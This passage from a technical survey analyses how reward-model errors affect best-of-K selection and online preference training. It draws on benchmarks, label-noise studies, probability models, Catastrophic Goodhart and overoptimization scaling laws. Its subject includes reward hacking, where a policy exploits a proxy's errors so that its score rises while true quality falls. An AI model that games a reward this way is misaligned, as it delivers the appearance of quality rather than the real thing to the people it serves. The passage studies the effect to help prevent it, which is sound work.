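Accuracy is 98.4% on off-topic answers but 66.3% on precise instructions, which suggests that it falls when answers differ in only one respect. But the two categories also test different skills, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap between answers.

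*SESSE* (2026) provides another indirect measurement, using a method that breaks a judgment into separate votes. The votes came out even on some of 1,000 held-out pairs from RewardBench. When the same language models judged each pair as a whole, Gemini Flash Lite was right on 88.0% of the pairs with a clear vote and 67.9% of the pairs with an even vote. Only about 26 pairs had an even vote, so the second figure is rough. Qwen2-VL-7B, a weaker judge, had even votes on 213 pairs. It was right on 66.7% of those and 69.8% of the rest, a difference well within chance. An even vote reflects the judge's uncertainty, which isn't quite the same as the two answers being close in quality. The judges were also language models prompted to compare answers, rather than reward models trained to output scores.

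The ties category in RewardBench 2 is closer to the problem of ranking a candidate list, because its prompts have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. The score depends on whether every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model scores "red" far above "green", training will push the policy toward "red" even though both answers are equally good.

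The top model overall scored 81.2 on ties, and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored 90.6. Two smaller models from the top model's family, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, scored only 67.7 and 67.4, although their overall averages were about 75. A model with a good average can therefore still have arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. Some later results on the benchmark omit the ties category. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of instructions for language-model judges, dropped these prompts because it asked its judges to pick a single best answer.

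Rounding creates further ties, like those in 444 of the 3,854 five-answer lists in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. The reward model ran in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits, in which the steps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. The step is 0.0625 near the median score, 0.125 above 16 and 0.25 above 32. The 95th percentile of the scores was 36, so the rounding was coarsest among the highest scores, which determine the winner. Sorting software orders tied answers by something irrelevant, such as their position in the batch. Exact ties would be much more common in longer lists, because a list of 16 contains 120 pairs and a list of five contains only 10.

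Near-ties were more common than exact ties. Another 1,131 lists (29%) had no exact tie but contained neighbouring answers less than 0.5 apart, while the median gap between first and last place was 17.93. If the scores are read as Bradley–Terry rewards, a lead of 0.5 means that the higher-scoring answer would be preferred 62% of the time. The paper excluded both kinds of list, which left 2,279 for its experiments. Scoring in higher precision would remove most exact ties, but ranking answers that differ by only 0.03 would still be mostly guesswork.

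The average scores of the five sources suggest that a single policy's answers would be much closer in quality. The weakest source averaged 4.02 and came last in 80% of the lists, while the other four averaged between 16.74 and 18.67. Most of the wide gap between first and last place therefore came from one weak source, which an online loop would not have. Two of the other sources were the same 7-billion-parameter model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and their averages differed by only 0.84. Individual answers to a prompt vary more than these averages do, so 0.84 understates the typical gap between two samples. Even so, ranking one policy's answers would not include the easiest comparisons in these lists.

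### Random errors

One way to estimate random error is to train several reward models on the same data and measure how much their scores differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did this with ten output layers on a shared network, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They scored the preferred answers from four parts of RewardBench and computed the variance of the ten scores for each answer. The median variance exceeded 3.81 in every part, or a standard deviation of about 2.

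Banerjee and colleagues found that the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer's scores also varied widely across the ten output layers. The layers therefore differed by more than a constant added to every score, which would have left their rankings identical. Suppose, for illustration, that random errors in this gap are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A true lead of 4 would then be reversed 2% of the time, and a true lead of 1 would be reversed 31% of the time.

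The measured disagreement is only a rough guide to the error of an ordinary reward model. Ten fully separate networks would probably disagree more, because these ten shared everything except the last layer. But the last layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement may come from their random starting weights.

Scoring an answer twice with the same reward model does not reduce this kind of error. A trained reward model gives an answer essentially the same score every time, so the error repeats. Averaging the scores of several separately trained models does help, but only with errors the models don't share.

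Some of the error comes from the preference labels used for training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling mistakes, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
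| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The last figure is hard to take literally, because two-way preference labels that were wrong 47.77% of the time would be little better than coin flips. An automatic check of this kind can't easily tell a mistaken label from a close call, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts nearly even verdicts. The low figures may be underestimates, because a program that looks for inconsistent labels will miss mistakes that follow a consistent pattern. These percentages also don't give the reward model's own error rate, because isolated labelling mistakes partly cancel out in training.

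### Systematic errors

Picking the top-scored answer from a list magnifies the effect of even a small correlation between length and score. Dong and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 and 0.06. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution, the highest-scored of 16 answers would be about a third of a standard deviation longer than average with a correlation of 0.19, and about a tenth with 0.06. The larger correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in scores, and some of it may be legitimate, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

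A reward model's bias toward longer answers can go undetected on a benchmark whose better answers also tend to be longer. To guard against this, RewardBench includes a subset of 95 prompts whose better and worse answers come from two models with similar average answer lengths.

Systematic errors can also depend on the topic. When Zhou and colleagues tested judgments of harmlessness, some models were right more than 70% of the time on sex-related prompts, while others did worse than chance. Accuracy clearly below chance, which is about 50% on pairs, means that a model prefers the wrong kind of answer. All the models were weak on privacy and intellectual property. Among the ten best models, those that ranked higher for helpfulness tended to rank lower for harmlessness (correlation −0.57).

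Zhou and colleagues noticed that reward models tended to favour one particular model's answers when the candidates came from several large models. They considered the resulting scores unreliable and avoided such mixtures in their selection tests, but did not report the size of the effect. This bias matters less in an online loop, where the candidates come from one policy, because a bonus that applies to all of them doesn't change their order.

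### Accuracy and results in training

Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model selects answers. Malik and colleagues had one fine-tuned model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction-following, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Reward models that do well on the benchmark, where answers come from mixed sources, therefore also tend to do well on answers from a single policy. The correlation compares reward models with one another and doesn't measure how often any of them chose wrongly.

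Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with five candidates per prompt. Accuracy on these five-candidate lists generally predicted the results better than accuracy on pairs did, and RewardBench scores predicted them poorly. This is a good reason to prefer benchmarks whose format matches the task.

Training results were less predictable from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies. The model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO on the same preference data raised it to 60.3. Below a certain level, higher benchmark scores went with better training results. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, whose failure rates ranged from about a half to under a third, all produced policies about as good as DPO's.

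That result is encouraging for anyone training on imperfect scores, but Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline from overoptimization. PPO also uses the scores themselves, so the result doesn't directly show how DPO would respond to errors in a ranking.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They were trained from a different base model than the policy, or on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap for the reward models with a different base. The experiment doesn't establish why a shared origin matters, but it is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that reward models become less accurate as the policy moves away from the data they were trained on. A benchmark cannot detect that decline if its answers stay fixed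 while the policy changes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy alone is not enough. It analyses how long policy-gradient training takes to raise true quality by a given amount, and proves that progress is slow when the reward model gives the policy's own answers nearly equal scores. The standard formula for the gradient of the expected reward on one prompt shows why:

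$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\|\le \text{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2}.$$

Here r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt and std(r) is the standard deviation of its scores. When the scores barely vary, the gradient must be small, however accurate the ranking is. For example, suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D. One reward model scores them 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, which ranks them perfectly. Another scores them 2.9, 3.1, 0.4 and −1.0, which swaps the top two. The second model is less accurate, but the standard deviation of its scores is about 150 times as large, so they allow a far larger gradient toward A and B and away from C and D.

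A more accurate reward model therefore does not always train a better policy. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since the same reward model can give one policy's answers widely different scores and another's nearly equal ones. This may partly explain why high-scoring reward models failed in some of the PPO runs, though Malik and colleagues did not test this.

Reward scores that are close together would not slow DPO or GRPO in the same way, because both train at full strength even when the differences are tiny. The risk with these methods is that they train on differences that are only noise.

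Random error can also make the results of training vary from run to run. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, 80 times with ordinary PPO on the average score from their ten output layers, using a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. In 29% of the runs, the trained policy ended up worse than the model it started from. When they trained another 80 policies with a stronger penalty for changing the probability of answers on which the ten scores disagreed, only 5% ended up worse. The stronger penalty reduced the risk of a bad run, but the average quality of the two groups was statistically indistinguishable.

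## What probability theory predicts as the list grows

Random scoring errors alone do not make a longer candidate list (a larger K) harmful. A simple probability model shows why, and what other problems must be present for a longer list to do harm.

### A model with normal noise

Suppose the true quality q of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is s = q + e, where the error e is independent of q and has the same distribution. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

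For two random answers, the difference in score has a correlation of ρ = 1/√2 with the difference in quality. The two differences have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π = 25%, so the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The best models ranked 82–84% of Zhou and colleagues' helpfulness pairs correctly, but those answers came from 14 different language models and were probably easier to tell apart than one policy's answers.

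Every pair in a list has the same 25% chance of being in the wrong order, so the expected number of misordered pairs is 0.25 × K(K−1)/2. For the best-vs-worst pair, the score gap matters. Given its score, an answer's quality is normal with mean s/2 and variance 1/2. The chance that the top-scored answer is really worse than the bottom-scored one is therefore

$$P(\text{reversed})=\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(-\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{2}\right)\right],$$

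where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap widens with K, so the probability falls.

| K | Pairs | Expected misordered pairs | Best-vs-worst pair reversed | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 11% | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 4% | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 120 | 30 | 1% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 496 | 124 | 0.4% | 2.93 | 1.46 |

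As the number of answers K grows, the best-ranked answer is more likely to be truly better than the worst-ranked one, but the full ranking is less likely to be correct, because it is correct only if every shorter ranking inside it is correct. Mistakes are most likely between neighbours, which are in the wrong order about 39% of the time at K = 8 and about 46% at K = 32. A loss that uses the whole ranking trains on many of these nearly random comparisons, whereas a loss that uses only the best and worst answers avoids them.

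As the list grows, the top-ranked answer is also less likely to be worse than the policy's average answer. In this model, the chance is exactly 1/(K+1), or 20% at K = 4 and 3% at K = 32. But the top-ranked answer falls further short of the best answer in the list, because reward-model noise makes it improve more slowly than the best answer does. The average gap is 0.30 at K = 4 and 0.61 at K = 32.

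### Selection overstates quality

The reward model has no bias across all answers, but picking the highest score favours answers with lucky errors as well as good answers. Because quality and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the winner's score on average, so the score is on average twice the answer's true quality. Researchers sometimes call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who judged progress by the winners' scores would see a gain of 1.21 between K = 2 and K = 8, when the true gain was 0.61.

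More noise reduces the benefit of a longer list without reversing it. If m_K is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, the winner's true quality is ρ × m_K on average, where ρ is now the correlation between score and quality across answers. Tripling the noise variance lowers ρ from 0.71 to 0.5. The scores then misorder a third of random pairs, but the winner's quality still rises with K. It rises slowly because m_K grows roughly like the square root of log K.

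The same formula applies whenever score and quality are jointly normal, even if the reward model's errors correlate with quality. In these cases, a reward model that does better than chance on random pairs selects better answers as K increases, and one that does worse than chance selects worse answers from K = 2 onward. For quality to rise and then fall as K increases, the relationship between score and quality must be different at high scores than at ordinary ones.

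### How far one round can move the policy

A longer list also changes the policy more when training succeeds in imitating the winners. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the distribution of winners as a reweighting of the original policy:

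$$\pi_K(y\mid x)=K\,u^{K-1}\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

At K = 8, the highest-scoring answers become eight times as likely, and those with middling scores become one-sixteenth as likely. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of K.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winners. It equals log K + (K−1) × E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/K for the top of K draws. This gives

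$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_K\,\|\,\pi)=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K},$$

which is 0.64 at K = 4, 1.20 at K = 8 and 2.50 at K = 32. The accuracy of the scores does not enter the formula. A reward model that assigned every answer a meaningless fixed score would move the policy just as far as a perfect one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It assumes that the policy has so many possible answers that it almost never repeats one. If a policy can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large K becomes. When no answer has a probability above δ, the true divergence is within 2K(K−1)δ of the formula. This gap is negligible for long answers. With K = 32 and δ of one in a million, it is at most 0.002.

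If the scores are correct, the winner beats a fresh answer from the original policy K/(K+1) of the time. Gui and colleagues found that this is within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence. Noisy scores lower the true win rate at that divergence. In the normal-noise model, the winner at K = 8 beats a fresh answer 89% of the time according to the scores, but the true rate is about 78%.

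These limits apply to the winners and to a policy that copies them, but DPO on best-vs-worst pairs can exceed them. Gui and colleagues calculated how strongly the distribution of winners favours the best answer over the worst, relative to the original policy. The average log-ratio is (K−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K−1)), or 18.1 at K = 8. With β = 0.1, this gives an implicit reward margin of 1.8. At that margin, the DPO loss still pushes the two answers apart with a weight of 0.14. Fixed scores always rank the same two answers in the same order, so no pairs with the opposite label counteract the push. Gui and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with one that targets the calculated value.

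### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose that the reward model scores 99% of answers perfectly but gives a random 1% a bonus of 10. It orders about 99% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the noisy model. But whenever the list contains an overrated answer, one wins. The winner's average true quality is 1.3 at K = 8, peaks at around 1.5 when K is between 16 and 32, and falls to 0.8 at K = 256, where the noisy model would reach 2.0. Accuracy on random pairs therefore does not determine which reward model is safer with a long list.

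In this example, quality eventually recovers as the list grows. A list of 1,000 contains about ten overrated answers. They all have the same bonus, so the best of them ranks first, and its quality averages about 1.5. If the bonuses were heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest, the answer with the largest bonus would rank first instead, and its quality would be no better than average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general form of this result for answers whose score exceeds a threshold t, as t grows without limit. This differs slightly from taking the best of K, but lengthening the list has a similar effect to raising t because the winner of a longer list has a higher score. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for the lognormal and power-law distributions.

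- If the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, the average quality of the selected answers returns to the policy's ordinary average. Selection achieves nothing in the limit.
- If the errors are independent and have very light tails, as normal errors do, the average quality of the selected answers rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

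The difference arises because, with normal errors, a very high score usually comes from a good answer with a large positive error, while with heavy-tailed errors it usually comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous one. The KL penalty does not fix this. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any expected score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, by very rarely producing hugely overrated answers.

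One group of researchers found little sign of heavy tails in reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normal with a smaller reward model but were ambiguous with Starling. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only modestly high scores, on sequences the language model would almost never write. But these tests covered only two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured scores rather than errors. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to reveal much about errors rarer than one in 16,000, although such errors would seldom appear in a list of 8 or 16 candidates.

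Capping the scores would limit the size of an error in GRPO, where the scores determine the advantages. It would not fully solve the problem in methods that use only the order, such as best-vs-worst selection, because an overrated answer that ranked first would still be first or tied for first.

### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, and they give an example in which the result fails despite light tails. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers perfectly. The average error is zero at every level of quality.

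Very high scores then come mostly from middling answers. For every excellent answer that scores above 4, more than 500 middling ones do too. Average quality is about 0.87 at a score of 2, 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as scores keep rising, but the normal formula implies that it slowly climbs back toward 1, the upper edge of the noisy range. Their point still holds after this correction, because average quality remains limited, whereas with independent noise it would keep growing without limit.

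A reward model could have this weakness if it learned mostly from typical answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that a larger K selects more unusual answers, which a reward model often scores highly because of superficial features. They observed the expected rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at K = 512. Under such conditions, the reward model's errors are concentrated in unusual answers, and a longer list makes it more likely that the top-ranked answer is one the model badly overrates.

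Quality may also change direction more than once as selection becomes stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which true quality changes direction at most once, and calls the point where further selection starts to do harm the *hacking threshold*. Quality should have a single peak if the average quality of candidates rises with their score up to some level and falls beyond it. In the example with the bonus of 10, quality instead rises, falls and rises again. A developer who measures quality at only a few values of K could therefore misjudge whether it will rise or fall as K grows.

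### Repeated rounds

Selection compounds over rounds of online training. Suppose each round made the policy reproduce the distribution of its winners exactly, and the reward model stayed frozen. After one round, an answer that scored above a share u of the original policy's answers would score above a share u^K of the new policy's. Two rounds with the same K would therefore amount to picking the best of K² answers from the original policy, and T rounds to picking the best of K^T. With K = 8, three rounds would amount to picking the best of 512, with a KL divergence from the original policy of up to 5.24.

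In practice, training reproduces the top-ranked candidates only approximately, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. The kind of error also matters, because the policy can learn to imitate a feature that the reward model systematically favours, such as length, but not random errors in the scores.

The two kinds of error can look identical in a single round. Let the score be a + L, where a is the substance of an answer and L is its length, both standard normal and independent. If length has no effect on true quality, L acts like the random noise in the first model. At K = 8, the winner is on average 1.01 standard deviations above the mean in both substance and length. A policy trained on these winners would write better and longer answers.

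The damage appears when true quality depends on length. Suppose true quality is a − 0.3L², so answers get worse as they move further from a sensible length. The table shows the result of exact imitation with K = 8 in every round. The numbers are again calculated, and the penalty is illustrative.

| Rounds completed | Equivalent single list | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
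| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 64 | 3.31 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 512 | 4.30 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 5.13 | 0.42 |

The score rises in every round, but true quality starts to fall in the third. This overoptimization occurs without heavy tails and with a list of only eight candidates. A single list of 64 would bring the policy to peak true quality in one round, and a second round with the same K would take it well past that peak. A safe value of K therefore depends on how many rounds follow and on whether developers correct the reward model between them.

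### Worst-case guarantees

The examples so far assume a particular pattern of errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer can guarantee without knowing the pattern. They analyzed choosing one answer to a single prompt, which is also how each round of online training gets its data. Their analysis makes three assumptions.

1. True quality and the reward model's score both lie between 0 and some maximum R.
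2. The reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on answers that the current policy writes. It may be much less accurate on rare answers, because these contribute little to the average.
3. The policy sometimes writes the kind of answer a better policy would write. Huang and colleagues measure this *coverage* by C, the average of π\*(y)/π(y) over answers from the better policy π\*. A low C means that good answers are easy to find.

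They prove that once K is large enough relative to C, the average shortfall of best-of-K against the better policy is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{K}+\sqrt{K}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term falls with K because a longer list is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because selection multiplies an answer's probability by K·u^(K−1), which can be as large as K. The mean squared error can therefore grow by a factor of up to K, and the root-mean-square error by a factor of up to √K. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.2 at K = 4 and 0.4 at K = 16. By K = 100 it is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

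A better proof could not remove the second term, because for any sufficiently large K, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the shortfall is about √K × ε, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose about one answer in K is overrated by √K × ε. The mean squared error is still only ε², but a list of K answers will probably contain an overrated one. This proves that a longer list can do harm, but not that it usually does. In the normal-noise model, a longer list always helps, even though the reward model's error is as large as the spread in quality.

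In the worst case, even the best choice of K leaves a shortfall that shrinks like ε^(2/3), while the smallest shortfall any method could guarantee shrinks like ε. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-K with a well-chosen K is close to optimal under a stricter form of coverage, in which the better policy never makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the current policy does. Huang and colleagues expect this stricter condition to fail badly for many language models.

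#### What pessimism restores

Their remedy is a form of *pessimism*, which means distrusting high estimates that rest on little evidence. The method samples K answers and sets a threshold λ from their scores. It then picks one answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and never picks an answer that scores below λ. An overrated answer is more likely to be picked than its rivals, but not certain to be. A parameter β, separate from the β in DPO, controls how widely the probability is spread across answers.

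With the right β, this method achieves the best possible guarantee, a shortfall of at most about √C × ε, for every sufficiently large K. Developers therefore no longer have to choose K to balance finding good answers against limiting the damage from errors. However, the guarantee only sets a minimum quality, so quality that starts above the minimum can still fall as K grows. The ideal β also depends on C and ε, which developers usually do not know. Yu and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of uncertainty from each answer's score, and they prove in a simplified linear model that this improves on ordinary selection.

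#### A different measure of success

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* questions the use of mean squared error to measure reward-model error and average quality to measure success. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the mean squared error but not the winner, and average quality has no clear numerical meaning when judges only compare answers. The paper instead measures success by win rate and error by the share of random pairs that the reward model misorders. Under these definitions, best-of-K with a well-chosen K is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate counts a rare, dreadful answer as only one loss, which removes the cases that made best-of-K look suboptimal.

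A long list can still do harm under this measure. The paper's bound on the loss from reward-model errors grows in proportion to the number of candidates, K, times the pairwise error rate. With an error rate of 25%, that product reaches 1 at K = 4, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for real reward models on close answers, and it doesn't help a developer choose between 8 and 32 candidates.

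The paper also proposes choosing at random from the top 1/M of the list instead of always taking the top answer. With M = 8 and 64 candidates, the method picks one of the top eight. The loss from errors then depends on M rather than on the list length K. When the errors are harmless, however, the method picks worse answers on average. In the normal-noise model, a random choice from the top eighth has an average true quality of about 1.16 at any list length, while the top answer of 64 averages 1.66.

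These guarantees cover a single selection from a fixed policy. In an online loop, the policy changes after each round, so the error ε and the coverage C change too.

### Comparisons that a longer list leaves out

A longer list has a drawback even when every ranking is correct. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied what a reward model learns from pairs in which a perfect judge picked the best of K answers. The rejected answer was either the worst on the list or one chosen at random from the rest. Developers create such data when they retrain the reward model between rounds, and best-vs-worst DPO uses the same pairs and the same form of loss.

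The benefit of a larger K is a wider *margin*, the difference between the scores that the trained reward model gives two answers. In the simplest version of their analysis, the rejected answer is an independent draw from the policy. With unlimited data, the reward model then learns scores in the correct order, and for a policy with very many possible answers the margin is

$$r(y)-r(y')=(K-1)\log\frac{u(y)}{u(y')}.$$

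The margin between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th grows from 0.59 at K = 2 to 4.1 at K = 8. A wide margin makes the order easier to learn from limited data, because a small error in either score is less likely to reverse it. These margins depend on how the developer built the dataset as well as on the answers, since increasing K widens them without making any answer better or worse.

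The drawback of a longer list is lower *connectivity*, a measure of how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. When connectivity is low, two reward models can agree on nearly all of the training pairs and still disagree about many others. For example, if each pair consists of the best and worst of K candidates, both answers come from the middle half of the policy's answers by quality only if all K candidates do. The probability of this is 1/2^K, or 25% at K = 2, 6% at K = 4 and 0.4% at K = 8. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with a fixed, finite set of answers, the training pairs eventually shrink to one comparison, between the best possible answer and the worst. If the rejected answer is chosen at random, they shrink to comparisons between the best answer and each of the others.

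Margins grow linearly with K, while part of the bound on connectivity falls exponentially. The best K therefore depends on the number of training pairs. Wide margins matter more when there are few pairs, but with many pairs the reward model already estimates its scores well, so the missing comparisons become the main limit.

Pukdee and colleagues found this crossover in synthetic data. With small datasets, larger lists gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onward, lists of two (K = 2) did at least as well as larger lists, and with 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 points higher with K = 2 than with K = 8.

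The crossover did not appear with real text, in an experiment where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and an existing reward model supplied the correct order. Larger lists again helped when pairs were scarce, but with more pairs, K = 2 only matched them. Training on 2,048 pairs from lists of 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs from lists of 2, and the shorter lists needed half as many generated answers. This suggests that missing comparisons are a minor problem for ordinary preference data, and that the stronger argument for short lists is that they need fewer generated answers. If people label the data, longer lists may still be worthwhile, because the reward model then learns more from each label.

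The policy that writes the answers also affects the learned margin between any two of them, which grows with the share of the policy's answers that fall between the two in quality. When Pukdee and colleagues tested this on a safety dataset, making low-scoring answers more common improved accuracy, and making high-scoring ones more common reduced it substantially. Online training tends to push the policy toward high-scoring answers, so later rounds may supply fewer of the mediocre answers that help a reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

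Their analysis covers the reward model but not the effect on the policy. A policy can write good answers without being able to order mediocre ones, so best-vs-worst DPO may lose little by leaving those out. A retrained reward model is more at risk because it must next rank answers from a single policy, many of them close in quality. Adding every pair from the list would restore the missing comparisons, but those are the ones a noisy judge labels least reliably. In the normal-noise model at K = 8, the judge orders 96% of best-vs-worst pairs correctly but only about 61% of neighbouring pairs.

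## Simulations in which true quality is known

Whether a longer list of candidates helps or harms depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. A developer can't observe those errors directly, because nobody knows the true quality of every answer. Simulations avoid this problem by treating the scores of a second, stronger reward model as true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design because collecting enough human judgments was too expensive.

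1. A large *gold reward model* scores pairs of answers and labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one.
2. Researchers train a weaker reward model, the *proxy*, on those labels.
3. They optimize against the proxy, either by picking the best of K answers or by training a policy.
4. The gold model scores the results.

Under overoptimization, the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold model's score, which measures the real gain, stalls or falls.

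### The rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion, and a policy with 1.2 billion. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

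The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Quality rises faster at first when a is large and later falls steeply when b is large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula using lists of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the gold scores well on lists of up to 60,000.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-K curve peaks at d = a/(2b). At x times that distance, the policy's gain is 2x − x² times its peak gain. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical reward models, one whose curve peaks at K = 1,000 and one whose curve peaks at K = 16. Three rounds of exact imitation against a frozen reward model are equivalent to picking the best of 512 candidates when K = 8 and the best of 32,768 when K = 32.

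| List length | Share of peak gain, peak at K = 1,000 | Share of peak gain, peak at K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 54% |
| 8 | 70% | 96% |
| 32 | 88% | 97% |
| 512 | 100% | 52% |
| 32,768 | 93% | −59% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a single list of 32 does almost no harm even when 16 would have been ideal. Over three rounds with the weaker reward model, however, K = 8 would lose about half of the peak gain, and K = 32 would leave the policy worse than it started.

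For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d was roughly proportional to steps. If both patterns held exactly, a model trained for 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would be no better than the starting model.

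Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-K for the same gain, so the two can't be compared at equal KL. They look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-K, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

Overoptimization was less severe with larger proxies, and b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less in gold score than the smaller one because it started higher, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

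The gold score fell while the proxy score rose. If the proxies had made only random errors like those in the normal-noise model, the two scores would have risen together, so the proxies must also have made errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues think these errors came mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

A KL penalty did not prevent this. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that this result may depend on their training settings.

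They also calculated, rather than tested, what retraining the reward model might achieve. The calculation assumes that k successive reward models each guide an equal share of the distance d, that a and b stay the same for all of them, and that the distances add up. The final gain is then b·d·log k higher than with one reward model. At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, three reward models would give 2.1 times that gain. This assumes that each new reward model is as accurate on the improved policy's answers as the first was on the original ones. The judge in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* did not fully regain its original accuracy after its update.

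### How much selection the training data can support

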